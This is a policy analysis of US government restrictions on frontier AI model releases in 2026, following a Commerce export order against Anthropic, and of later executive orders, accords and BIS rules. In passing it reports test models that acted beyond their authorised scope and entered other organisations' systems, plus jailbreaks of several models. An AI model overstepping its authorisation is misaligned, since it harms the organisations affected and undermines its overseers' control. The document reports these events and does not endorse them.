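The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explained in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) how one decision can make a later one more likely even if nobody treats the first as a precedent. One way is by making the later decision less expensive to carry out. Suppose a city puts cameras on its street lamps to deter crime but doesn't keep the recordings. Voters might have rejected a system that stored the footage and recognised faces because it was too expensive. Once the cameras are up, adding those features costs much less, and some of those voters may support them.

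The June letter took Commerce little effort to write, but it cut American customers off from the models and drew complaints from allies. A remedy that lets officials get what they want with less damage could make them more willing to send another letter, but only if the damage was holding them back and the remedy remains in place. The main candidates for such a remedy are the classifier, the testing arrangements, stored customer data and nationality checks.

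The classifier makes further government demands only a little easier. It targets one technique, so a different jailbreak would probably need new training data and more testing. Anthropic's engineers now have practice at this, and officials have seen how quickly they can do it. But each additional classifier is likely to block more harmless requests, so repeated demands would make the product steadily worse for paying customers. The safety margin is an easier target. Anthropic says it can adjust the margin's size, and an official could ask for a larger one without identifying any particular flaw. Anthropic had that control before June, but the dispute drew attention to it.

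Early testing helps officials make requests more than it helps them issue orders. If they object to a model before its release, no customer has built anything on it, and the developer can change it or postpone the launch without a public shutdown. This makes the objection easier for the government to raise and for the developer to accept. After the release, early testing could make an order more awkward, because officials who had tested the model and raised no objection would have to explain what they had missed. But they would also have their own results instead of depending on a report from a company like Amazon, and this better evidence might strengthen an order or show that one was unnecessary.

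Anthropic's data retention policy came before the order, so it wasn't one of the concessions that got the order lifted. The policy, set at launch, was to keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days, even for business customers that normally had an agreement to store nothing. Those records could make some later orders easier to comply with. If officials demanded a list of accounts that had tried a certain technique, Anthropic could search a month of conversations instead of building a new logging system.

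Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after the launch because customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The change mattered most to companies with strict data protection or sovereignty rules. The month before, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor its frontier models for misuse without keeping customers' conversations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as an answer to the customers' complaints. The change would have made an order that depended on Anthropic's stored records harder to carry out for those business customers.

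Nationality checks are the closest match to Volokh's cameras, because they would let officials repeat the June order without cutting off Americans. But the privacy-policy change that HSF Kramer reported only allows Anthropic to collect the information. A working system would also have to verify what people claim and identify those who use the model through another company's software. Anthropic did not mention such a system among its fixes on 30 June.

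For Mythos 5, officials can already work from a list of approved organisations, which takes less work than checking each user. By Bove's count, the 26 June release covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government could narrow access by removing an organisation from the list. That is easier than restricting a consumer product, but it depends on Anthropic continuing to sell its most powerful model only to selected customers, as it did before the order.

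### How a standard could restrain officials

A shared standard could also make it harder for officials to make arbitrary demands. In June, they did not have to explain how serious the bypass was or why it justified a worldwide licence requirement. Under a published scale, a developer could ask which grade they had given the bypass and challenge their reasoning. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable for companies.

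Other observers also thought unpredictability was the main problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the industry was worried about arbitrary scrutiny, and treated an agreed way to classify jailbreaks as an important precondition for any formal model review. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the government had no set process for approving frontier models and could have one withdrawn with almost no notice. It suggested they consider open models they could run themselves.

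A scale limits officials only if they agree to use it, and Commerce made no such commitment in the reported parts of its letter. Courts can review export orders only narrowly, so a developer would struggle to win a case by showing that officials had ignored an industry rating. The scale could also make it easier for officials to write demands. For example, they could order every developer to withdraw any model with a CJS-3 jailbreak, though companies would at least know in advance what to avoid.

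The scale would protect some developers more than others. It compares a jailbreak with the tools already available, so a jailbreak that only unlocks what a rival's public model can do gets a low grade. The developer with the most capable model cannot rely on that comparison, because a jailbreak of its model may unlock something no other tool can do. Anthropic put itself in that position when it claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model.

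## How the next model releases were handled

Anthropic was still negotiating over Fable 5 when OpenAI was ready to launch a model with similar hacking skills. This time the government acted before the launch, with a request instead of an order. Developers held back several more models that autumn, mostly under their own policies. By November OpenAI had released a model more capable than any of these to paying customers on the day it was announced.

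### GPT-5.6 and the request to stagger it

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to be released first to a short list of trusted partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the office of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. In a memo quoted in Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026), Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

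The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, as Quartz (2026) relayed from Bloomberg. Everyone else had to wait, Americans included.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared their participation with the government, which is milder than Altman's "approving". Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports a description from OpenAI that falls between the two, in which the company sent names and officials gave feedback. If officials could remove names, their feedback amounted to approval, but it is not known whether they ever removed any.

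OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's, but there were signs of pressure. A source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. That Wednesday, Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier and had not yet withdrawn it. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman would probably have thought of export controls even if Lutnick did not mention them.

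Still, this was a request, and no report mentions an export-control letter to OpenAI. Commerce could have sent one privately, but that is unlikely because a letter like Anthropic's would have required OpenAI to keep out foreign users, and OpenAI's published terms for the preview did not mention nationality.

OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a gradual launch. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate its models' dangers. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI wrote that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and cited that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Roytburg and Nolan reported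 that OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts, so some delay might have happened without the government. But OpenAI also complained that the government's process kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, so without that process it would probably have given access to more than 20 partners.

During the preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the administration then approved the release. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three versions would launch on 9 July, and it released them to the public that day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

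A White House official disputed the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, pointing to the June executive order's bar on mandatory licensing. This was legally correct. The official also said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is harder to accept, since two White House offices had just asked a company to narrow the scope of a release, and the company had waited until officials finished testing.

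Critics thought the legal distinction mattered little in practice. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the regime "informal" and said it lacked consistent rules. He said it began when Mythos arrived in April, before Commerce wrote its letter.

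### Reports that the White House was choosing customers

On 17 July, eight days after the public launch of GPT-5.6, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' reprint of the article, cites two people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the users of its most powerful models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same for its cybersecurity models through its Daybreak programme. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future launches of this kind. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

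That week, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to work with companies on finding and fixing software flaws. An anonymous source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The clearinghouse's announced purpose did not require this. A White House official again said that the government does not approve releases and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

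The CNBC report fits what had happened to GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 in the preceding weeks, but it was less accurate as a forecast. CNBC thought Glasswing and Daybreak were in doubt, but by 11 August OpenAI was expanding Daybreak. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI created two tiers, Blue and Red, and offered approved users a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised searches for software flaws. Officials might have been approving Daybreak's customers privately. But press accounts of later launches describe OpenAI and Google as choosing who got access, and after so many leaks in June, a government approval system covering every partner would have been hard to keep out of the news.

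The administration also had a reason to hesitate, because restricting an American model protects less once a comparable foreign one is available. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to Fable and GPT-5.6 in performance and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had publicly defended the June order, wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race" and that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

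### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI itself paused its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, about a month before launch because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. The company planned a broad release but would give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. A phased rollout began two days later, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

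The stated basis for this restriction was OpenAI's own framework. The restriction was narrower than the one on the June preview, when almost nobody could use GPT-5.6 for anything. OpenAI intended ordinary customers to have Astra without its most dangerous skills.

OpenAI went further with the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its release in late September. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI feared that the model would do things its users had not authorised, whereas Commerce issued the June order because it feared what foreign users might do with Fable 5. OpenAI had also reported several incidents in which its test models got into other organisations' systems, and those incidents explain the cancellation better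 than Anthropic's experience in June does.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after its chief executive signed the White House accord. It first gave the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, out of concern that hackers could misuse it, and offered the US government early access. In early testing, Argon had found a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that, according to Google, other advanced models had missed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", in a post quoted in Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

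Google already had a system for vetting such users. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks on applicant organisations, forbids partners to share or sell access, and limits use to their internal security teams. Google sets the criteria and reviews the applicants. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists Fairwind among the company's own safeguards, next to model training and account enforcement.

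Google would release Argon widely only after testing it with US agencies and a small pool of trusted partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. Google set this condition itself, and nothing public shows that an official demanded it. But OpenAI had reluctantly accepted a very similar sequence in June, with a small first group, government testing and then a general launch.

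The two waits were also the same length. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, 13 days after the restricted launch. In the Gemini app, the model went to paying subscribers, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026). Both waits were well under the 30 days that the June executive order allows for government testing. The match may be a coincidence, since two weeks is a natural length for a last round of tests.

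### November: one restricted model and several open ones

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a few approved customers would get it at first because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful. The concern was well founded, since OpenAI's researchers had used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most internet servers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* adds that OpenAI meant to extend access over the following weeks, but only to approved customers in Daybreak's Red tier, and planned no general release.

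Twelve days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both had the Critical rating, yet they went to ChatGPT's paying users and outside developers on the same day, 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also presents them as available across its products.

OpenAI limited what the new models would do rather than who could use them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company tightened the default restrictions on high-risk hacking requests. OpenAI admitted that this blocked some legitimate research and made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Their underlying ability had grown. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the new Astra ran its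 own code on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It still failed all 15 of the hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets.

Google also released its later models without a known waiting period. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) dates Gemini 4 Carbon, the new flagship, to 10 November and Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. Neon, which outscored Carbon on one broad index of ability, began rolling out to developers and paying subscribers the day it launched.

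| Model | Instrument | Who could not use it | How long | Stated reason | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Government order requiring an export licence | Foreign persons by law, everyone in practice | 18 days | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; officials also cited the jailbreak | A new classifier and promises to the government |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | Government request | Everyone except about 20 partners at first | 13 days | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos | Government testing and meetings with officials |
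| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Company policy | For full hacking abilities, everyone except a small group of testers | No end date announced | Critical rating for hacking | Stronger safeguards for the general version |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Company decision | All customers | Never released | Failure to stay reliably within authorised scope | None; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Company policy, with voluntary government testing | Everyone except vetted testers | 13 days | Possible misuse by hackers | Tests with US agencies and trusted partners |
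| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Company policy | Everyone except selected security customers | No general release planned | Possible misuse by hackers | Approval as a Daybreak Red customer |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Company policy | No group of paying users; the model refuses more hacking requests | Not applicable | Critical rating for hacking | Tighter default refusals |

### Was the June order a precedent for these restrictions?

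Commerce is not known to have sent another AI developer an "is informed" letter about access to a model. The most telling case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which would have been an obvious target if, as Anthropic feared, any narrow jailbreak justified an order. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's admission in the system card, its safety document for the models, that its tests had found "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response and launched them. No order is known to have followed from the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in two rival models in July, either. If officials had adopted June's strict standard as a general rule, they would have had several occasions to apply it.

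The most unusual condition that GPT-5.6 shared with Anthropic's models was government review of individual customers. On 26 June, OpenAI began its preview with a list of partners known to the government, and Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations. The administration had already been reviewing lists of Mythos users before the order of 12 June, so the practice did not originate with that order. If officials used a template for OpenAI, it was probably that earlier arrangement, which Anthropic had joined without an order.

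Officials also did not cite the order. The source who explained the request to Axios said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was "suddenly taking a heavier hand". The same source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models. The developers did not cite the order either. OpenAI's June post attributes the preview to the government's request and the company's own caution, and Google's published reason for restricting Argon was the model's danger.

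This supports a rival explanation that companies and officials would have held back models with strong hacking skills whether or not Commerce had written to Anthropic. Anthropic had released its first Mythos model only to selected organisations in April. In May OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to people who defend critical infrastructure, according to Claw Times, a small AI news site. Most of the autumn restrictions continue that practice. The companies keep the full hacking abilities for vetted customers and sell everyone else a version that refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic had divided Mythos 5 from Fable 5 in the same way before any official objected.

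The explanation fits GPT-5.6 less well. OpenAI had rated that model below Critical and wanted to sell it widely, but held it back for 13 days. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had rated Critical, to all its paying users at once. If hacking ability alone had determined the delay, it would have been longer for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-5.6.

By then, OpenAI had made the new model refuse more, and rivals were selling models of similar strength, so releasing another added less danger. The government had also finished its testing framework, which remained unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials may have tested GPT-6.2 under that framework before the launch, which would have left no reason for a public delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government had stopped intervening or had started intervening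 earlier and less publicly.

In June, by contrast, there was no framework, the dispute with Anthropic was unresolved, and officials were improvising. The alarm over Mythos that produced the order most likely also prompted the request to OpenAI. The order itself probably influenced OpenAI's answer, since OpenAI had just watched Commerce force a rival's models offline and had good reason to agree to a short delay. That effect was temporary, and it is hard to find in the October and November releases. Argon is the possible exception, because Google made government testing a step toward general release. But Anthropic had already tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before launching it, so that step was not new.

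The promise to coordinate with the government bound only Anthropic, so the company's own later models would be a better test of it. By mid-November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked first on the index where Neon came third. Any coordination before that release would have been private, so the release shows only that officials did not stop it.

### The assurance that other models would be spared

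Writing about the order on 15 June, Rozenshtein cited reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Those reports proved literally correct, since as far as the public knows, Commerce sent no other developer a letter like Anthropic's between June and early December. During that time, several companies released models that were better at hacking than Fable 5's rivals had been in June. In December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The milestones they announced concerned auditors and board committees, not approval of releases, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

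The assurance about export controls was less useful to customers waiting for GPT-5.6, because it did not cover requests. Within ten days of Rozenshtein's article, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to keep the model from nearly everyone. This restriction was in one respect broader than the order to Anthropic, which by its terms had left Americans in the United States free to use Fable 5. Technology executives complained that the White House and Commerce were giving them conflicting directions, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*. The assurance was also a weak guide to the future, since Kessler told Congress in July that BIS still had tools to limit the spread of models, and nobody in the administration is known to have promised not to use them.

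## Whether the one-off order turned into standing rules

Officials could make the June order to Anthropic last by writing its terms into a rule for every developer. By December 2026 the federal government had produced several texts on frontier models and remote computing. Two of them, an executive order and a House bill, came before the June order, so they cannot have resulted from it.

### The executive order and the House bill

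Officials had settled most of Executive Order 14409 well before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. Trump signed it on 2 June, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

Besides the 30 days of government access, section 3(b), printed in the Federal Register, lets developers ask officials whether a model still in development is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and work with officials to select the trusted partners who get the model early. So when officials reviewed OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 in late June, they were doing something Trump had provided for before the order to Anthropic.

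The review can last at most 30 days, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained that the government cannot veto the launch when it ends. Tech Times expected companies to join anyway, because cooperating could give them credibility with customers such as banks, hospitals and federal agencies.

Section 5 of the executive order limits the protection that developers get from the bar on mandatory licensing in section 3(c). Under section 5, the order leaves agencies' legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. Commerce could therefore demand export licences ten days later without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have sued to enforce section 3(c).

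The House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, dates from April 2025. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*.

The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the government control "remote access" to an item much as it now controls exports. The term covers access by a foreign person over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would not matter whether the French engineer was in Boston or Lyon, because either way he would be using a model on a distant server. Commerce would no longer have to argue that a model's reply is an export, but it would still have to show that the model is an item the statute covers. The definition also includes "negligent"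 access, which could expose a developer to liability if it does not know which of its users are foreign.

Even so, the bill would not by itself make the June letter lawful. It amends ten sections of ECRA but not section 4817, the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited, so Commerce would need a different basis for a new letter about remote access. The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of any regulations it expects to issue on remote access, including the risk they address and their effect on the American economy. Commerce could argue that this duty does not cover a letter to one company, because such a letter is not a regulation.

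WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described the bill as "proposed" on 18 November. It lapses if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The June order may influence what a later Congress does with the idea, but it cannot explain the 369 votes House members cast five months earlier.

### The unpublished testing framework

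The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework, so officials were working on it during and after the dispute with Anthropic. The finished framework could include rules based on what happened in June, such as a deadline for fixing a reported jailbreak or a condition about foreign customers. Outsiders cannot check because the administration has kept the document confidential.

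In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules. They also claimed that the process includes a power to "deny or restrict access for the general public". The executive order gives officials no such power, though OpenAI had by then kept GPT-5.6 from the public for 13 days at officials' request.

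The June order probably affected the framework most by adding a threat to it. The executive order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out, but Kessler's testimony in July tied its voluntary path to BIS's powers, and Commerce had just shown it was willing to use them. This affects policy even though no published rule contains it, and a later official could abandon the position without changing any text.

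### The Accord and its deadlines

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking into systems
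- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the auditors' reports

None of this involves the government testing a model, approving a release or keeping out foreign users. In June, Commerce worried about what foreign users might do with Fable 5, whereas the Accord's hacking clause concerns models that get into computer systems in ways their developers did not intend. The Crowell & Moring lawyers cited recent breaches by AI agents as one reason for growing concern about safety. They thought the White House had moved "in the other direction" since June, towards what Trump called self-policing.

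One sentence in the accord resembles something Anthropic offered to get its models back. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. On 30 June, Anthropic had promised to work on a common standard with officials and competitors. But the Biden administration negotiated voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies back in 2023, and AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The Crowell & Moring lawyers warned that the meetings may also lead to antitrust claims, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

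The Accord set no dates. CNA (2026) reported that officials met representatives of the signatories on 3 December and announced some dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, set no penalty for missing a date.

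At the same meeting, participants repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials published no assessment of Fable 5 in June. This one-sentence reassurance gives outsiders little to check, but it shows that officials can respond to an alarming new ability without restricting any product.

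### Bills that would bind developers

The Accord says that it "may make sense" over time to turn its steps into law. A law based on those steps would contain little of the June order. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress was considering a bill in October called the FRONTIER Act that included many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. The firm's account of the bill mentions neither a licence for releasing a model nor any limit on "is informed" letters. States have already passed binding laws that require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. These laws also focus on what a developer must disclose and have checked, rather than on who may use its models.

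The AI Kill Switch Act, which a member of Congress introduced in July, is closer to the order in time and, judging by its name, in remedy. Its timing is consistent with the June shutdown having influenced it. But any member can introduce a bill, so this one is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole wants.

A law restraining Commerce would also be a lasting effect of the order. The questions that four House members sent Lutnick in June outline what such a law might require. Until Congress passes one, Commerce can send another letter without answering those questions.

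### The November rule on remote computing

BIS announced the most substantial new binding text, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Judging by its title, it could be a general version of the June letter, which also concerned remote use of American technology.

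American companies already needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The rule restricts this by adding section 744.24 to the export regulations. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of how much work chips can do.

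The duty can also fall on whoever holds the chips after they leave the United States. According to National Law Review (2026), a foreign data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later starts selling that much computing power to a Chinese company. The sender must gather information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

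This BIS rule differs greatly from the June letter. Both apply worldwide, but the rule covers only customers connected to one of the listed countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. BIS will review licence applications under the rule case by case, whereas the foreign military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited carried a presumption of denial. The rule also exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content to shoppers and viewers, if the company files a report. Lutnick's letter exempted no harmless uses. Anthropic had hours to react to the letter, while the rule gives existing data centres three months.

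The rule does mention models in one passage of its preamble. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this passage, in which BIS explains when a data centre is supplying computing power "for" a Chinese company. This includes renting capacity to a customer from outside China that is training models for that company or "providing SI models" to it. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of "AI". Suppose a firm in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia, runs a model on them and sells the service to a company in Shanghai. If the computing power exceeds the limit, anyone who knows of the arrangement and sends chips to that data centre needs a licence.

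This passage comes closest to a standing rule on access to models, but the licence is for the chips. The model matters only as evidence of who benefits from the computing power. The quoted words do not specify whether "providing" a model means handing over its weights or letting the customer use it online. A developer that runs its model in American data centres exports no chips, so the rule does not appear to affect its users abroad, including those in Shanghai.

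Neither the BIS (2026) announcement nor the National Law Review summary mentions access to models or the June order. Earlier BIS actions also explain the policy without the order. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) required, among other conditions for exporting certain chips to China, that the recipient screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

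The November rule may not show what BIS wanted. Its announcement says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this unusual statement as a sign that departments had disagreed about issuing the rule. Lutnick had signed the June letter himself, but his department attributes the November rule to others, so the rule is poor evidence that Commerce was generalising from its experience with Anthropic.

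The rule could nevertheless help officials who want to send another letter about a model. It lets BIS extend the data-centre requirement by informing a particular party that its exports pose an unacceptable risk, which adds another use of private letters to the regulations. But the clause applies to chips and related items, and it looks like ordinary drafting because BIS had similar clauses before June, including the one Lutnick relied on.

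BIS says in the preamble that an existing control on chips sent "for" a Chinese company "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. On this reading, renting out the chips' computing power could have broken the law even before November. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that read the control more narrowly to disclose their violations. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call such assertions contestable. If BIS is willing to read an older rule as covering remote computing, it might also read one as covering remote use of a model, which is roughly what Commerce did in June.

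Other evidence in the record favors developers. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to control remote access. The appeals court in Washington gives little weight to unenacted bills, but an agency's own request for a power is somewhat better evidence that it doubted it already had that power. WilmerHale also describes the November rule as an exception, for AI chips, to the guidance that renting out computing power is not an export. If that is right, the guidance still applies to cloud services generally, and BIS passed up an obvious opportunity to announce that the June letter had changed the guidance.

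### The end of the control on model weights

The November rule also repealed the only general export control on AI models. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly set up worldwide licensing for chips, with terms that varied by country group. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

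Developers never had to comply. The requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Kessler himself gave enforcement staff that instruction. The repeal in November 2026 carried out a decision made more than a year before the June order, so it cannot be a reaction to what happened to Anthropic.

BIS did choose what to put in its place, however. It kept and extended controls on chips but wrote no new ones for weights. By then Commerce had required a worldwide licence for two models on national-security grounds. Officials who wanted to make the June restrictions permanent could have kept 4E091 and changed its trigger from the amount of computing used in training to a measure of hacking ability. They did not, which is fairly good evidence that the order was not the first draft of a rule, though the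 evidence would be stronger if BIS had been in charge of the drafting.

Even if BIS had kept 4E091, the entry would not have reproduced the June order. It controlled copies of the weights, so a developer could have gone on serving foreign users from American servers without a licence under that entry. A company could also have calculated before launch whether its model met the entry's threshold, whereas the June letter named two products and gave no technical threshold.

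Without a general control, officials worried about one model's weights have to rely on other powers, and the quickest is a letter to its developer. Repealing 4E091 removed a burden from every developer of large models, but it may also have made case-by-case orders more attractive. Kessler's record is consistent with a preference for such orders. He stopped his staff from enforcing a general rule and a year later defended a letter to one company.

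### What is left of the order

The table compares each thing officials used or asked for in June with the texts in force or circulating by early December 2026.

| What officials used or asked for in June | Where it appears in December | Older than the order? |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for every foreign user of a named model | In no published text | No |
| Control over remote use | In a binding rule, but for advanced chips that serve companies based in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | The policy is older; the rule is not |
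| Control over a model's weights | In no general rule, since BIS removed 4E091 | Yes, though BIS never enforced it |
| A private letter that creates a licence requirement | In binding rules, including the new one on data centres | Yes |
| Government testing before release | In the voluntary framework | Yes |
| Official review of a model's first customers | In the executive order behind the same framework | Yes |
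| Safeguards against dangerous uses | In the Accord, which is voluntary | Company safeguards are older; the Accord is not |
| A promise to coordinate on future models | In Lutnick's letter to Anthropic alone | No |

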